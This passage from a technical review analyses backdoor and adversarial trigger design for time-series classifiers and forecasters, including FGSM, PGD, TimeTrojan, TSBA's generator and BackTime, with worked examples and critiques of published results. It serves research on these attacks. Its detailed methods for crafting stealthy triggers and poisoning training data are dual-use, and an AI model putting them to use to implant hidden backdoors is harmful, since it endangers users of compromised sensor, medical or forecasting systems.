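Xiang and colleagues attack forecasting models, which predict future values instead of a label. They alternate more often, updating the trigger every three epochs (passes through the training data) by default. Their objective also penalises abrupt changes in the trigger and values outside the historical range.

### FGSM, PGD and JSMA

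One backward pass through a neural network computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every input value. Together these derivatives form the gradient, which gives how a small change at each time step would raise or lower the loss.

The single step of FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, can also aim for a particular label. The attacker moves every value by ε in the direction that lowers the loss for that label:

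$$\delta=-\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x),\tilde y)\big)$$

For example, a classifier with two classes, "target" and "other", might take a series of five points, multiply each value by a weight and add up the results. The sum s is the log-odds of the target class, so that class has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The derivative of the loss with respect to each value is −(1 − p) times that value's weight. With ε = 0.1, FGSM gives the following trigger.

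| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weight | 0.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Derivative of the loss | −0.42 | 0.85 | 1.70 | −1.27 | −0.68 |
| Trigger | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Triggered series | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The score rises from −1.72 to −1.14, and the probability of the target class from 15% to 24%. No other change within the bound would raise the score further, because this classifier is linear. It still predicts "other", so the attacker has to train it to predict the target class when the trigger is present.

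Suppose the attacker wants the model to give "target" a probability of 90% with the trigger and "other" a probability of 90% without it. The trigger must then raise the score by 4.4, from −2.2 to 2.2. A trigger of size 0.1 at every step can do that only if the absolute weights add up to 44, and they now add up to 5.8. The smallest sufficient change increases the absolute value of every weight by about 7.6 and adds a constant to the score to keep the clean series at −2.2.

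Larger weights also amplify ordinary noise. For example, measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.05 at each time step would move the score by about 0.14 before this training and about 1.0 after it. Roughly 1.3% of clean recordings of the same series would then get the wrong label, whereas almost none did before. With a trigger of 0.2, smaller weights suffice, so the noise moves the score by only 0.5 and almost no clean recordings are mislabelled. A deep network can respond to the trigger more selectively than five weights can, but it too must react more sharply to small changes as the trigger gets fainter.

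PGD, projected gradient descent, uses the same clipped loop as BIM, with steps of size α and a fresh gradient for each, but usually starts from a random point within the bound:

$$\delta \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),\tilde y)\big)\Big)$$

In the five-point example, PGD would produce the same trigger as FGSM, because the signs of the weights don't depend on the input. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the series changes, so a step that helped at first can later become counterproductive, and PGD can correct it.

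JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, selects the inputs with the most influence on the output and changes only those. In the example, these are time steps 3 and 4. Changing each by 0.1 raises the score by 0.35, which is 60% of what FGSM achieves by changing all five. To match FGSM, each change would have to be about 0.17. JSMA leaves most of the series untouched, but these larger changes may stand out more.

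Huang and colleagues generated triggers with FGSM, PGD and JSMA, drawing a wrong label separately for each series. They set ε to 0.3 for FGSM and PGD, and ran PGD for 20 steps and JSMA for 10. If the series have unit variance, 0.3 is about 11% of the range of a sine wave. The table gives averages over five networks, in per cent.

| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy without a backdoor | FGSM: ASR / clean accuracy | PGD: ASR / clean accuracy | JSMA: ASR / clean accuracy |
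|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 3 | 83.8 | 75.5 / 82.0 | 90.9 / 82.3 | 75.5 / 78.8 |
| Climate | 3 | 93.3 | 77.2 / 93.0 | 86.3 / 93.8 | 73.0 / 91.5 |
| Stock | 3 | 39.8 | 77.5 / 35.5 | 88.8 / 34.0 | 81.8 / 34.2 |
| ElectricDevices | 7 | 68.7 | 33.1 / 64.6 | 74.2 / 64.6 | 49.0 / 63.9 |
| Epilepsy | 4 | 94.9 | 43.6 / 80.4 | 79.6 / 89.1 | 72.0 / 87.3 |
| RacketSports | 4 | 84.6 | 45.3 / 76.4 | 73.8 / 75.4 | 82.3 / 81.0 |
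| UWave | 8 | 78.6 | 30.4 / 66.1 | 62.0 / 66.1 | 48.9 / 70.7 |
| Eye | 2 | 96.0 | 87.0 / 87.3 | 98.8 / 94.5 | 89.3 / 92.0 |

PGD beats FGSM on all eight datasets with the same bound, by 9 to 41 percentage points, so recomputing the gradient helps. PGD also has a higher ASR than JSMA on every dataset except RacketSports, although the comparison isn't quite fair to JSMA, which ran for half as many steps. Huang and colleagues write that JSMA outperforms the plain dynamic attacks because it chooses its positions carefully, but their comparison is with FGSM on Epilepsy.

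ASR differs widely between networks, which the averages don't show. On UWave, PGD reaches 89.8% with DynamicConv and 21.6% with the LSTM. On every dataset, PGD's lowest ASR is with either the LSTM or the plain convolutional network.

The models also learn some patterns that are specific to the training series. PGD's average ASR falls from 98.3% on the training set to 79.6% on the test set for Epilepsy, and from 92.4% to 73.8% for RacketSports. Huang and colleagues infer that the triggers lack features that models can easily learn and generalise. The networks may also have memorised many of the poisoned series, since Epilepsy has only 220 training series and RacketSports only 242.

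### TimeTrojan

TimeTrojan was an early attempt to design optimised triggers specifically for time series. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning based Time Series Classification* that most existing backdoor techniques fail on time-series classifiers because the data have unusual characteristics. In the abstract, they report analysing what makes a backdoor effective and using that analysis to draw up practical principles for trigger design, but they do not list the principles there.

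Ding and colleagues then treat the trigger as the solution to a constrained multi-objective problem, which has several goals that may conflict and limits that no solution may exceed. Whether a trigger with an ASR of 95% and an RMS of 0.10 is better than one with an ASR of 90% and an RMS of 0.05 depends on how much extra visibility the attacker will accept for five more points of ASR. The attacker can combine the goals in a weighted sum or turn one of them into a limit, such as a maximum amplitude. It is unclear from the abstract which goals TimeTrojan weighs against each other and which it turns into limits. They designed an iterative learning algorithm to solve the problem, and it works with many kinds of deep classifier.

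Later papers describe part of TimeTrojan's procedure. According to Xiang and colleagues, it uses gradient saliency maps to find the time steps that most affect the target class, places the trigger there and tunes its values by differential evolution. The first step therefore resembles JSMA's. Huang and colleagues call the version they test TimeTrojan-DE and describe its search as a genetic algorithm. Their description carries some weight because Huang and two co-authors of that paper, Zhang and Yang, also worked on TimeTrojan.

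Ding and colleagues tested the attack on six classifiers and six real-world datasets. They report that in most cases it achieved a 100% ASR without affecting accuracy on clean samples. The unchanged accuracy rules out models that give every input the target label. If each pairing of a classifier with a dataset counts as a case, "most" could mean as few as 19 out of 36, so up to 17 results may have been weaker. When Huang and colleagues retested the attack on three datasets, the average ASR ranged from 89.5% to 100%.

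Ding and colleagues conclude that the results imply the adversary completely controls the classifiers' behaviour, but the evidence supports a narrower claim. A 100% ASR means that every triggered test series received the label the attacker wanted. It doesn't show that the trigger would still work with a different sensor, after software filtering or on recordings from new patients.

### How differential evolution finds a trigger

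Differential evolution searches without gradients. It keeps a population of candidate triggers, each of them a list of numbers, and improves them over many generations in three steps. For each candidate u, mutation picks three others, a, b and c, and combines them into a mutant:

$$v=a+F\,(b-c)$$

The factor F controls how far the mutant lies from a. Crossover then builds a trial trigger by taking randomly chosen values from the mutant and the rest from u. Selection runs the model on the series with u and with the trial trigger, and keeps whichever trigger gives the lower loss.

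Suppose a saliency map has picked time steps 3 and 4 of the five-point series, so each candidate contains two numbers. Let u be (0.02, 0.03), and let a, b and c be (−0.04, 0.05), (−0.06, 0.01) and (0.02, −0.05). With F = 0.5, the mutant is (−0.08, 0.08). If crossover takes the first number from the mutant and the second from u, the trial trigger is (−0.08, 0.03). With weights of −2.0 and 1.5 at these two steps, the trial trigger raises the score by 0.205 and u raises it by only 0.005, so the trial trigger replaces u in the next generation.

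Early in a search, the candidates lie far apart, so b − c is large and the mutants explore widely. As the population gathers around good solutions, the differences shrink and so do the steps. The search needs only the model's output, so an attacker can include requirements that have no useful gradient, such as readings in whole watts or a limit on the number of changed time steps. It also works for attackers who can query a model but can't see its weights. If Xiang and colleagues describe TimeTrojan correctly, it still needs the weights, because it uses saliency maps, which require gradients.

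Evolutionary search with a population of 50 needs about 5,000 model evaluations over 100 generations for a single series, whereas PGD with 20 steps needs 20 forward and 20 backward passes. PGD needs fewer because each backward pass gives a useful direction of change for every time step at once, while selection only compares complete triggers.

Optimising a trigger takes more computation on a longer series for two reasons. Each evaluation takes longer, particularly in a recurrent network, which has to process the time steps one after another. If the trigger covers the whole series, there are also more values to find. The typical overlap between a random direction and the best direction shrinks as one over the square root of the number of values, from about 0.45 with five values to 0.06 with 315. The directions in differential evolution become less random as the population improves, but this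 doesn't help in the early generations. Users often enlarge the population when there are more values, which further increases the number of evaluations. Restricting the trigger to a few influential time steps keeps the number of values small.

Huang and colleagues timed TimeTrojan with a bidirectional recurrent network. It took about 32 seconds per series at 30 time steps and 350 seconds at 315. The time grew roughly in proportion to the length, which suggests that the number of evaluations stayed about the same and each one became slower. However, the datasets also differ in their number of channels.

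Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2024) used an evolutionary algorithm in *LADDER* to make triggers for images. They argue that optimising a single objective in a single domain, such as pixel values, leaves visible or spectral anomalies. Their algorithm optimises several objectives in two domains at once and requires no prior knowledge of the victim's model.

### Optimised triggers since 2025

*TimeTrojan*'s successors have mostly returned to gradients. FreqBack, the attack that Huang and colleagues propose, optimises the trigger's frequency components instead of its values at each time step. They first add a small wave of each frequency to the clean series, one channel at a time, and record how much the model's loss rises on average. The results form a heatmap S of the model's sensitivity to each frequency. If p contains the trigger's frequency components and F⁻¹ converts them back into a signal,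 FreqBack minimises

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\mathcal F^{-1}(p)),\tilde y\big)+\frac{\alpha}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lVert S_m-p_m\rVert_2^2+\beta\Big(\lVert p\rVert_2^2+\lVert\mathcal F^{-1}(p)\rVert_2^2\Big)$$

with α = 30 and β = 10. The first term pushes the series towards the target label, the second draws the trigger's spectrum towards the heatmap, and the third keeps the trigger small. Huang and colleagues present the third term as a limit in both the frequency and the time domain. But a signal's energy is the same in both, apart from a constant factor, so the two halves penalise the same quantity. Neither half distinguishes a smooth trigger from a rough one, and the objective sets no maximum for any single time step.

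The published algorithm also computes a new heatmap from the test set before it makes the test triggers. The heatmap's formula uses the true labels of the series, which an attacker altering live signals might not have. The attacker could instead reuse the heatmap from the training set, as the paper's main text suggests.

Dong and colleagues also use PGD in TrojanTime, but to replace missing training data rather than to optimise the trigger, which is static. Their attacker has no access to the original training data, so they alter series from an unrelated dataset instead. For each series and each of the model's classes, PGD takes 50 steps of 0.01, without an amplitude bound, to make the model assign the series to that class. These changes don't need to be imperceptible, because the series never leave the attacker's computer. Without this step, the ASR on ECG5000 fell from 100% to 43.2% for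 InceptionTime, but only from 99.9% to 90.4% for LSTMFCN.

Research on optimised triggers has also moved towards forecasting. *TimeGuard* (2026), a study of defences for forecasting models, cites only TimeTrojan, TSBA and a 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues as earlier attacks on time-series classification. A forecasting model processes a long recording through a sliding window, which may contain only part of the trigger. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) therefore optimises the trigger only on windows that contain all of it, and weights those windows partly by how much of the target pattern falls within the forecast. Attacks on classifiers of whole series avoid this problem because each triggered series contains the entire trigger.

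### Triggers for correctly labelled data

Changed labels can reveal an attack to anyone who checks the training data. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) defines a clean-label attack as one in which the attacker adds the trigger only to samples that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. In the heartbeat example, the attacker would add the ripple only to beats that are actually normal.

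The model learns the ripple only weakly, because the rest of the beat is already enough to predict the right label. When the linear classifier from the FGSM example trains on a triggered series with the target label, the update to its weights is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability it already gives that label. This factor is 0.85 for a mislabelled beat with p = 0.15 and 0.02 for a correctly labelled one with p = 0.98, so the trigger in the correctly labelled beat has about one fortieth of the influence on the weights.

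*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a method that avoids this problem for images. It perturbs images of the target class towards other classes before adding the trigger. This makes the images harder to classify, so the model relies more on the trigger. In the linear example, lowering p from 0.98 to 0.3 would raise the factor from 0.02 to 0.7. The hidden trigger attack instead slightly alters images of the target class until the network represents them much like images that carry the trigger, so the training set never contains the trigger itself.

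*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) traces clean-label attacks to work from 2019 and finds that they generally have lower success rates than attacks that change labels, despite higher poisoning rates. For time series, the 2019 method would require two hidden changes in each poisoned series, one to make it harder to classify and one to serve as the trigger. Both would have to fit in perhaps 140 values, and even one change would leave little room for the other.

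The archives' small size also makes poisoning harder to hide. A 10% poisoning rate on Epilepsy's standard training set means altering about 14 series. If the four classes are about equal in size, the target class has only 34 series, so the attacker would have to alter about 40% of them. An inspector comparing recordings within that class would see about 14 altered series alongside 20 clean ones.

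Xiang and colleagues face a similar problem in forecasting. Poisoning windows whose true future already resembles the target pattern barely changes the training labels and makes the association easy to fit, but the model might then learn to predict the pattern from the window's other features instead of the trigger. So by default they draw only 30% of the poisoned windows from this group and the rest from windows whose future looks least like the target.

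## How does a generator network make a trigger for each input?

PGD and differential evolution start a new search for every series the attacker wants to alter. A trigger generator moves this work into training. It is a neural network g with weights φ that takes a series and outputs a trigger of the same length. The attacker looks for weights that solve

$$\min_{\varphi}\ \sum_i \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+g_\varphi(x_i)),\,y_t\big)$$

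where y_t is the target label. A search for one series has T unknowns, the values of its trigger. Here the unknowns are the generator's weights, which all series share. After training, one forward pass turns a new signal into its trigger. That trigger may be weaker than one from a separate search, because the same weights have to serve every signal. Huang and colleagues criticise generative attacks for their high computational cost, but most of it presumably falls in training the extra network, not in using it.

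Attacks on image classifiers used generators first. Jiang and colleagues describe two such attacks that preceded their own, TSBA. An input-aware attack from 2020 generates a different pattern for each image and forces each pattern to work only on its own image. LIRA, from 2021, learns the best trigger while it poisons the classifier. Xiang and colleagues describe similar joint training in TrojanFlow, a 2022 attack on network traffic classifiers.

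TSBA adopts the joint training but not the requirement that each trigger work on only one input. Nothing in its published algorithm prevents the trigger for one heartbeat from activating the backdoor when added to another, and Jiang and colleagues do not report swapping triggers between series. The triggers are sample-specific in that the generator computes each one from the series it will be added to, but they may still have much in common.

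### How TSBA trains its generator

TSBA enforces its amplitude bound, 10% of each series' range, by clipping the generator's output. If G(x) is the triggered series, then

$$G(x)=x+\operatorname{clip}_{[-\xi,\,\xi]}\big(g(x)\big),\qquad \xi=0.1\,(x_{\max}-x_{\min})$$

The training runs as follows.

1. The classifier trains on clean series for 20 epochs. An untrained classifier would give the generator no useful gradient, because its output doesn't yet depend on what separates the classes.
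2. The attacker picks 10% of the training series at random and keeps this selection to the end.
3. With the classifier fixed, the generator trains on the selected series to lower the classifier's cross-entropy for the target label on G(x).
4. The updated generator makes a new triggered copy of each selected series. These copies, with the target label, join the full clean training set and replace the copies from the previous round.
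5. With the generator fixed, the classifier trains on the combined set.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat for up to 500 epochs. Each network trains for one pass through its data before training switches to the other, whereas Huang and colleagues train the model to convergence in each of their three rounds. The triggered copies are added to the clean set, so every selected series appears twice, once with its true label and once with the trigger and the target label. The copies make up 9% of the combined data.

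Jiang and colleagues update the triggers during training because simple fixed patterns were hard to plant in their experiments. They suggest that the clean signal tends to mask a faint trigger during training, so the generator must produce stronger triggers while the classifier learns to respond to them. The generator's updates then shrink as the classifier becomes more confident of the target label.

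### What the network can respond to

The generator is small by current standards, with about 1.5 million weights for a univariate series. Its first layer has 128 convolutional filters, each 15 time steps wide, and its second has 512, each 21 steps wide. These layers feed a fully connected layer with 256 units, then a final fully connected layer that outputs one value per time step through a tanh function.

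Jiang and colleagues list layer sizes that keep every time step separate, so the fully connected layers apparently work on one step at a time. If so, each trigger value depends only on its own time step and the 17 on either side, 35 in all. That is a quarter of an ECG5000 heartbeat but only 3% of a 1,092-step Haptics series. Away from the ends of the series, the same local shape would always get the same trigger, and a flat stretch would get a constant one.

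This design may also explain how the generator learns from so little data. In BirdChicken, it trains on about four series, but each contains some 500 overlapping windows of 35 steps. The design probably also favours smooth triggers on smooth signals. When a signal changes slowly, neighbouring windows are nearly the same, so the network's output tends to change slowly. On a noisy signal, the output can be noisy.

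The tanh keeps the generator's output between −1 and 1 in the data's own units, so the 10% bound limits the trigger only when that bound is below 1. For a sine wave of unit variance, the bound is 0.28, so the clipping sets the limit. For a heart rate recorded between 60 and 160 beats per minute, the bound would be 10, but the tanh would cap the trigger at 1.

The generator's handling of multiple channels is less clear. The number of filters grows with the number of channels, and the KickvsPunch dataset has 62 channels but only 26 series. If every filter in the second layer combined all the outputs of the first, that layer alone would have 5.3 billion weights. More likely, the convolutions handle each channel separately, in which case little of the network would coordinate the changes across channels.

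The generator receives the series but no target label, which is enough for a single-label attack. In a random-label attack, it cannot adapt the trigger to the target label unless there are only two classes, in which case the series itself determines the wrong label. If Huang and colleagues did not modify the generator, this may explain why they measured average ASRs below 50% for TSBA with random labels on every dataset except Eye, which has two classes.

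### The missing discriminator

Jiang and colleagues write that they use generative adversarial networks (GANs), and that their triggered series are therefore as realistic as real ones. Xiang and colleagues repeat the description. A GAN consists of a generator G and a discriminator D, which train against each other:

$$\min_{G}\max_{D}\ \mathbb E_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb E_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

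Here x is a real sample, z is the generator's input, and D outputs the probability that a sample is real. Any consistent difference that the discriminator finds between real and generated samples raises the generator's loss, so training makes the GAN's output resemble its training data.

TSBA also trains two networks in turn, the generator and the time-series classifier. The classifier outputs the class of a series, not whether the series is real. Both networks lower the same cross-entropy on the triggered series, so they do not work against each other. The published algorithm has no discriminator and no other loss that measures realism, and it explicitly restrains only the size of the generator's output.

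Suppose the generator could add either a gentle bump or a sawtooth to a heartbeat, both within the bound. If the classifier gives the target label a probability of 0.99 in both cases, the two triggers have the same loss. If the sawtooth raises the probability to 0.999, it has the lower loss, although it is easier to see. In Pialla and colleagues' experiments with adversarial examples, the attack fooled networks more often without its smoothness penalty, which suggests that such cases are common.

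The claim of realism therefore rests on the triggers that the trained generators happened to produce. Jiang and colleagues support it with the triggers' RMS and plots in which the triggers look smooth. But Huang and colleagues analysed TSBA's triggers for a bidirectional recurrent network on RacketSports and found mostly middle and high frequencies. A generator trained without a realism loss can produce smooth triggers on one dataset and rough ones on another.

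Adding a discriminator would not guarantee imperceptible triggers. On the smallest datasets, it could memorise the real series and treat everything else as fake. One round of BirdChicken's cross-validation, for example, has just 36 real series to learn from. A discriminator also compares a series with the dataset in general, so it could accept a disordered heartbeat that the generator had turned into a convincing normal one, even though a cardiologist who knew the patient would see that the beat had changed.

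### Results on 13 datasets

Jiang and colleagues tested TSBA with a TCN, a residual network and an LSTM on eight univariate and five multivariate datasets, 39 experiments in all. The target label was always the dataset's first class. The table shows their results as percentages, averaged over the three networks. In the last column, a single universal generator made the triggers for all the datasets.

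| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy without a backdoor | Attacker trains: ASR / clean accuracy | Victim retrains: ASR / clean accuracy | Victim retrains, universal generator: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BirdChicken | 2 | 94.0 | 100 / 91.7 | 93.3 / 88.7 | 90.7 |
| ECG5000 | 5 | 94.2 | 99.8 / 92.3 | 86.4 / 89.2 | 85.1 |
| Earthquakes | 2 | 72.1 | 99.9 / 70.2 | 78.8 / 66.4 | 75.8 |
| ElectricDevices | 7 | 72.2 | 99.7 / 70.5 | 82.0 / 67.2 | 79.5 |
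| Haptics | 5 | 51.9 | 99.4 / 51.0 | 87.8 / 48.2 | 86.0 |
| PowerCons | 2 | 88.1 | 100 / 83.9 | 77.6 / 81.8 | 76.9 |
| ShapeletSim | 2 | 72.9 | 99.7 / 68.8 | 84.8 / 66.1 | 82.7 |
| Wine | 2 | 67.0 | 97.0 / 64.5 | 78.6 / 64.2 | 77.7 |
| ArabicDigits | 10 | 97.7 | 96.3 / 95.2 | 77.1 / 92.2 | 74.9 |
| ECG | 2 | 86.8 | 100 / 85.0 | 81.9 / 82.4 | 80.1 |
| KickvsPunch | 2 | 52.1 | 97.7 / 51.2 | 76.1 / 49.5 | 77.6 |
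| NetFlow | 2 | 85.2 | 100 / 82.3 | 83.9 / 80.3 | 83.3 |
| UWave | 8 | 89.9 | 97.8 / 86.8 | 72.9 / 84.2 | 71.0 |

When the attacker controls training, Jiang and colleagues report an ASR of 100% in 19 of the 39 experiments and an average of 98.2% in the rest. Clean accuracy falls by 2.45 percentage points on univariate data and 2.25 on multivariate data. When the victim trains a new classifier on the poisoned data, the ASR averages 81.6%, and clean accuracy falls by 5.09 points on univariate data and 4.63 on multivariate data.

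Eight of the 13 datasets have only two classes, so the ASR could be considerably inflated if it counts inputs that already belong to the target class. This would not affect any retraining result with an ASR of 100%, because every input counted was classified as the target class.

The scores may also be somewhat too high. Jiang and colleagues stopped training when the ASR and clean accuracy were best on the validation data from their ten-fold cross-validation, and they mention no separate test set. Picking the best of up to 500 epochs on the same few series used for the final score would inflate that score. They don't report how much the results varied between folds. One round of cross-validation over BirdChicken's 40 series can only produce accuracies that are multiples of 2.5%, but the accuracies they list include 92, 94 and 96%, so the averages probably cover several runs.

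### Why retraining weakens the attack

The ASR is 17 points lower when the victim retrains, probably in part because the generator fits one particular classifier. The attacker trains the generator and a classifier together for up to 500 epochs, so they adapt to each other. The victim's classifier learns different weights, and the generator is not trained further to fit them.

The victim's network also trains on less varied triggers. The attacker's classifier gets a new version of every trigger in each epoch, which makes individual triggers harder to memorise, but the victim's poisoned dataset contains only the final version of each.

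Jiang and colleagues mention the missing clean copies only to explain the lower clean accuracy. Suppose a disordered heartbeat carries the trigger and the label "normal". If its clean copy, labelled "disordered", is also in the training set, the two series differ only by the trigger, so the classifier has to respond to the trigger to fit both labels. Without the clean copy, it can fit the wrong label by memorising that beat. It then learns less about the trigger, which would lower the ASR, and may classify similar clean beats as "normal", which would lower the clean accuracy.

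No experiment separates these explanations. Adding the clean twins to the victim's training set and changing nothing else would test the last one. Jiang and colleagues also list one architecture for each result, so their table doesn't show how much further the ASR would fall if the victim chose a different kind of network from the attacker's.

### How far a generator gets without a backdoor

A generator that trains against the final classifier can also exploit weaknesses that nobody planted. Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data*, offer a rough idea of how far this goes. Despite the title, they never alter the classifier or its training data, so their triggers are adversarial examples. Their generator is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then expands it again. It minimises

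$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y_t\big)+\lambda\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2$$

where δ is the generator's output and λ sets how heavily a large trigger counts against it. In their related work, Chathoth and Lee call the network GAN-based, although it too has no discriminator.

Chathoth and Lee tested their attack on a gait dataset, in which a classifier decides whether two recordings of walking come from the same person, and on two datasets of everyday activities, MotionSense and UCI HAR. The classifiers mislabelled 91% of the triggered inputs on the gait dataset, 98% on MotionSense and 97% on UCI HAR. The average absolute changes to the inputs were 0.22, 0.08 and 0.09 in the data's units, in the same order. Chathoth and Lee describe the attack as black-box, meaning the attacker sees only the classifier's outputs. But their algorithm computes the generator's gradient from the classifier's loss,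 which normally requires the classifier's weights.

In another experiment, the generator and the classifier trained on separate data. The attack's success rate stayed at 95% or more on the two activity datasets. On the gait data, it rose from 54% to 81% as the generator's share of the data grew from 10% to 70%. However, because 20% was always kept for testing, the classifier's share shrank from 70% to 10%, which may have made it easier to attack.

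The difference between the two sets of figures is not meaningful, because these datasets are much larger than most of TSBA's and the autoencoder has a penalty where TSBA has a hard bound. But if a generator can reach 91 to 98% against classifiers without a backdoor, TSBA's near-perfect ASR under the attacker's control is weak evidence that the classifier learned the trigger.

### One generator for every dataset

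TSBA's universal generator gives better evidence. Jiang and colleagues wanted a generator that could poison a new dataset without further training. They added a third convolutional layer with 1,024 filters, each eight time steps long, and trained the generator on ten univariate UCR datasets that are not among the 13 in the table. They pooled these datasets and renumbered the classes. In each iteration, the algorithm draws a random sample of series and a random target class, then runs TSBA's training procedure on them.

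Jiang and colleagues then used the finished universal generator to poison 10% of each of the 13 original datasets, and trained classifiers on the results as a victim would. The attack success rate averages 80.1%, against 81.6% for generators trained on the dataset being attacked. The largest drop is four percentage points, and the universal generator does better in six of the 39 experiments. The paper's introduction gives a success rate of only 70%, close to the lowest result in its table (68.6%).

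The universal generator had never processed these datasets, and its target class kept changing during training, so it could hardly have learned to exploit an existing weakness toward one particular class of Haptics. Yet 86% of triggered inputs on Haptics, which has five classes, received the target label. The classifiers must have learned most of their response to the trigger from the poisoned data. Training the generator on the same dataset as the classifier adds only 1.5 points on average, so the same is probably true for dataset-specific generators when the victim retrains.

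If a classifier can learn to recognise the triggers from a tenth of its training series, the triggers must share some feature, even if they look different. This weakens the argument that sample-specific triggers give a defender no common pattern to find. The shared feature may be a texture that the generator leaves on any signal, which would fit a network that responds only to short windows. A fixed powerline hum, which needs no generator, averaged about 74% in Jiang and colleagues' experiments.

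The universal generator's results also cast doubt on their explanation for the lower clean accuracy. Its victim classifiers also train without the clean twins and outside the attacker's control, but they lose only about three points of clean accuracy instead of five. In five of the 39 experiments, the poisoned classifier is slightly more accurate than the clean one. Poisoning can't have caused that improvement, so differences of about a point between the attacks may be chance.

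On multivariate data, Jiang and colleagues apply the universal generator to each channel separately. ASR is only one point lower than with dataset-specific generators on the five multivariate datasets, and almost two points lower on the univariate ones. The loss of stealth may be larger. UWave records acceleration along three axes, and a generator that processes one axis at a time cannot keep its changes consistent with the other two.

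### Other ways to restrain a generator

When clipping cuts off a value during training, a small change in the generator's output no longer changes the trigger, so the gradient at that time step is zero. A smooth function that levels off towards the bound avoids the sharp cut.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BACKTIME*, adopted such a function for an attack on forecasting models. Their generator is a graph convolutional network, which passes information between related channels. During training it kept enlarging its triggers, possibly because forecasting models learn large deviations more easily. A penalty on amplitude took a lot of tuning, so they built the limit into the output:

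$$g=\Delta\cdot\tanh(\hat g)$$

Here ĝ is the network's raw output and Δ is the largest change allowed. Jiang and colleagues report an average RMS of about 2% of the range, far below TSBA's bound, so their triggers don't seem to have grown in the same way. This may be because a classifier's loss is almost zero once it confidently gives the target label. A forecasting model has to reproduce a whole target pattern, so there is usually some error left that a larger trigger could reduce.

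*Beyond Immediate Activation* replaces tanh with softsign, u/(1 + |u|), to get smoother output values. Here u is the raw output as a multiple of the bound. The table compares the three functions, and each cell gives the trigger value as a share of the bound, followed by the gradient.

| Raw output | Clipping | tanh | softsign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 / 1 | 0.46 / 0.79 | 0.33 / 0.44 |
| 2 | 1 / 0 | 0.96 / 0.07 | 0.67 / 0.11 |
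| 5 | 1 / 0 | 0.9999 / 0.0002 | 0.83 / 0.03 |

At a raw output of 5, tanh is almost as flat as clipping, while softsign still has some gradient and gives a smaller trigger. "Smoother" here describes how the trigger value depends on the raw output, not how the trigger changes over time, so a raw output that alternates between +5 and −5 still produces a sawtooth at 83% of the bound with softsign. *Beyond Immediate Activation* also sets each variable's bound in proportion to its standard deviation, which is less sensitive to outliers than the range.

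To influence the trigger's shape, Lin and colleagues add what they call a shape-aware loss. It is the absolute value of the trigger's sum over time, averaged over the attacked channels and multiplied by a weight:

$$\ell_{\text{norm}}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\Big|\sum_{t} g_{t,s}\Big|$$

where S is the set of attacked channels. Their reasoning is that real data contain rapid fluctuations, and that a trigger whose sum is near zero has to alternate between positive and negative values. But one change of sign is enough. Their triggers are four time steps long, and (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1) both have a loss of zero. So does a straight ramp from −0.1 to 0.1. The loss discourages a constant offset, but it doesn't make the trigger's frequencies match those of the data.

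BackTime's bound also has a different meaning from TSBA's. BackTime overwrites the four time steps with the last clean value before them plus the trigger. Δ therefore limits how far the new values can be from that earlier value, not from the measurements they replace. If traffic rises steeply at rush hour, the new values could differ from the true ones by much more than Δ.

A generator that attacks a live forecast can use only measurements from before the trigger, because the attacker cannot wait for later ones. TSBA's generator uses values on both sides of each time step, and its clipping needs the range of the whole series, so the attacker must have the complete recording before altering it.

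BackTime does more than TSBA's universal generator to coordinate triggers across variables. It extracts the low-frequency components of each variable's full history, measures how similar the variables are, and uses these similarities to connect them in the generator. Related variables then tend to get related triggers. This may not preserve the relationships between variables that a defender might check, because the loss has no term for them.

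Lin and colleagues also tested whether the attack transfers to another architecture, which Jiang and colleagues' table does not show. They trained the generator with one forecasting model, FEDformer, and used the poisoned traffic data to train another, TimesNet. TimesNet's mean error relative to the attacker's target pattern was 20.8, compared with 28.6 for a clean model on clean input. Its ordinary forecasting error rose from 20.0 to 21.2. Like TSBA, the attack first trains the surrogate model alone. When the surrogate instead started from random weights, the generator's performance fluctuated and training had difficulty converging.

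### Discriminators and diffusion models since 2025

Research on adversarial examples has used a generator with a real discriminator to attack time-series classifiers. Wang, He and colleagues (*An Adversarial Attack Method for Multivariate Time Series Classification Based on AdvGAN*, 2025) train a generator to perturb each series and a discriminator to judge whether the result is authentic. On three datasets from the UEA and UCR archives, they report a higher success rate at a similar mean squared error. That error measures the size of the change, so it doesn't show whether the discriminator made the series look more natural. No published backdoor attack on time-series classifiers seems to use a discriminator this way, or a variational autoencoder, another common type of generative model. The overview of earlier attacks in *TimeGuard* (May 2026) mentions neither.

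A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps. *CLIP-guided Diffusion Model for Backdoor Generation in Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition* (Briston, Kosyk and Kuniyih, 2026) uses one to alter motion-sensor recordings. At each step, a model that compares text with sensor data helps steer the recording towards signals that match a text description. The attacker manipulates this description, for example by using "An old man is running" for a recording of walking. The classifier under attack also compares signals with text and picks the activity that matches best.

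With 10% of the samples poisoned and ten examples per activity, the classifier's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell from 0.99 to 0.96 on Skoda, a dataset of car-assembly work, and from 0.93 to 0.87 on Opportunity, a dataset of daily activities. On Skoda, the average ASR rose from 60% with five examples per activity to 90% with 20.

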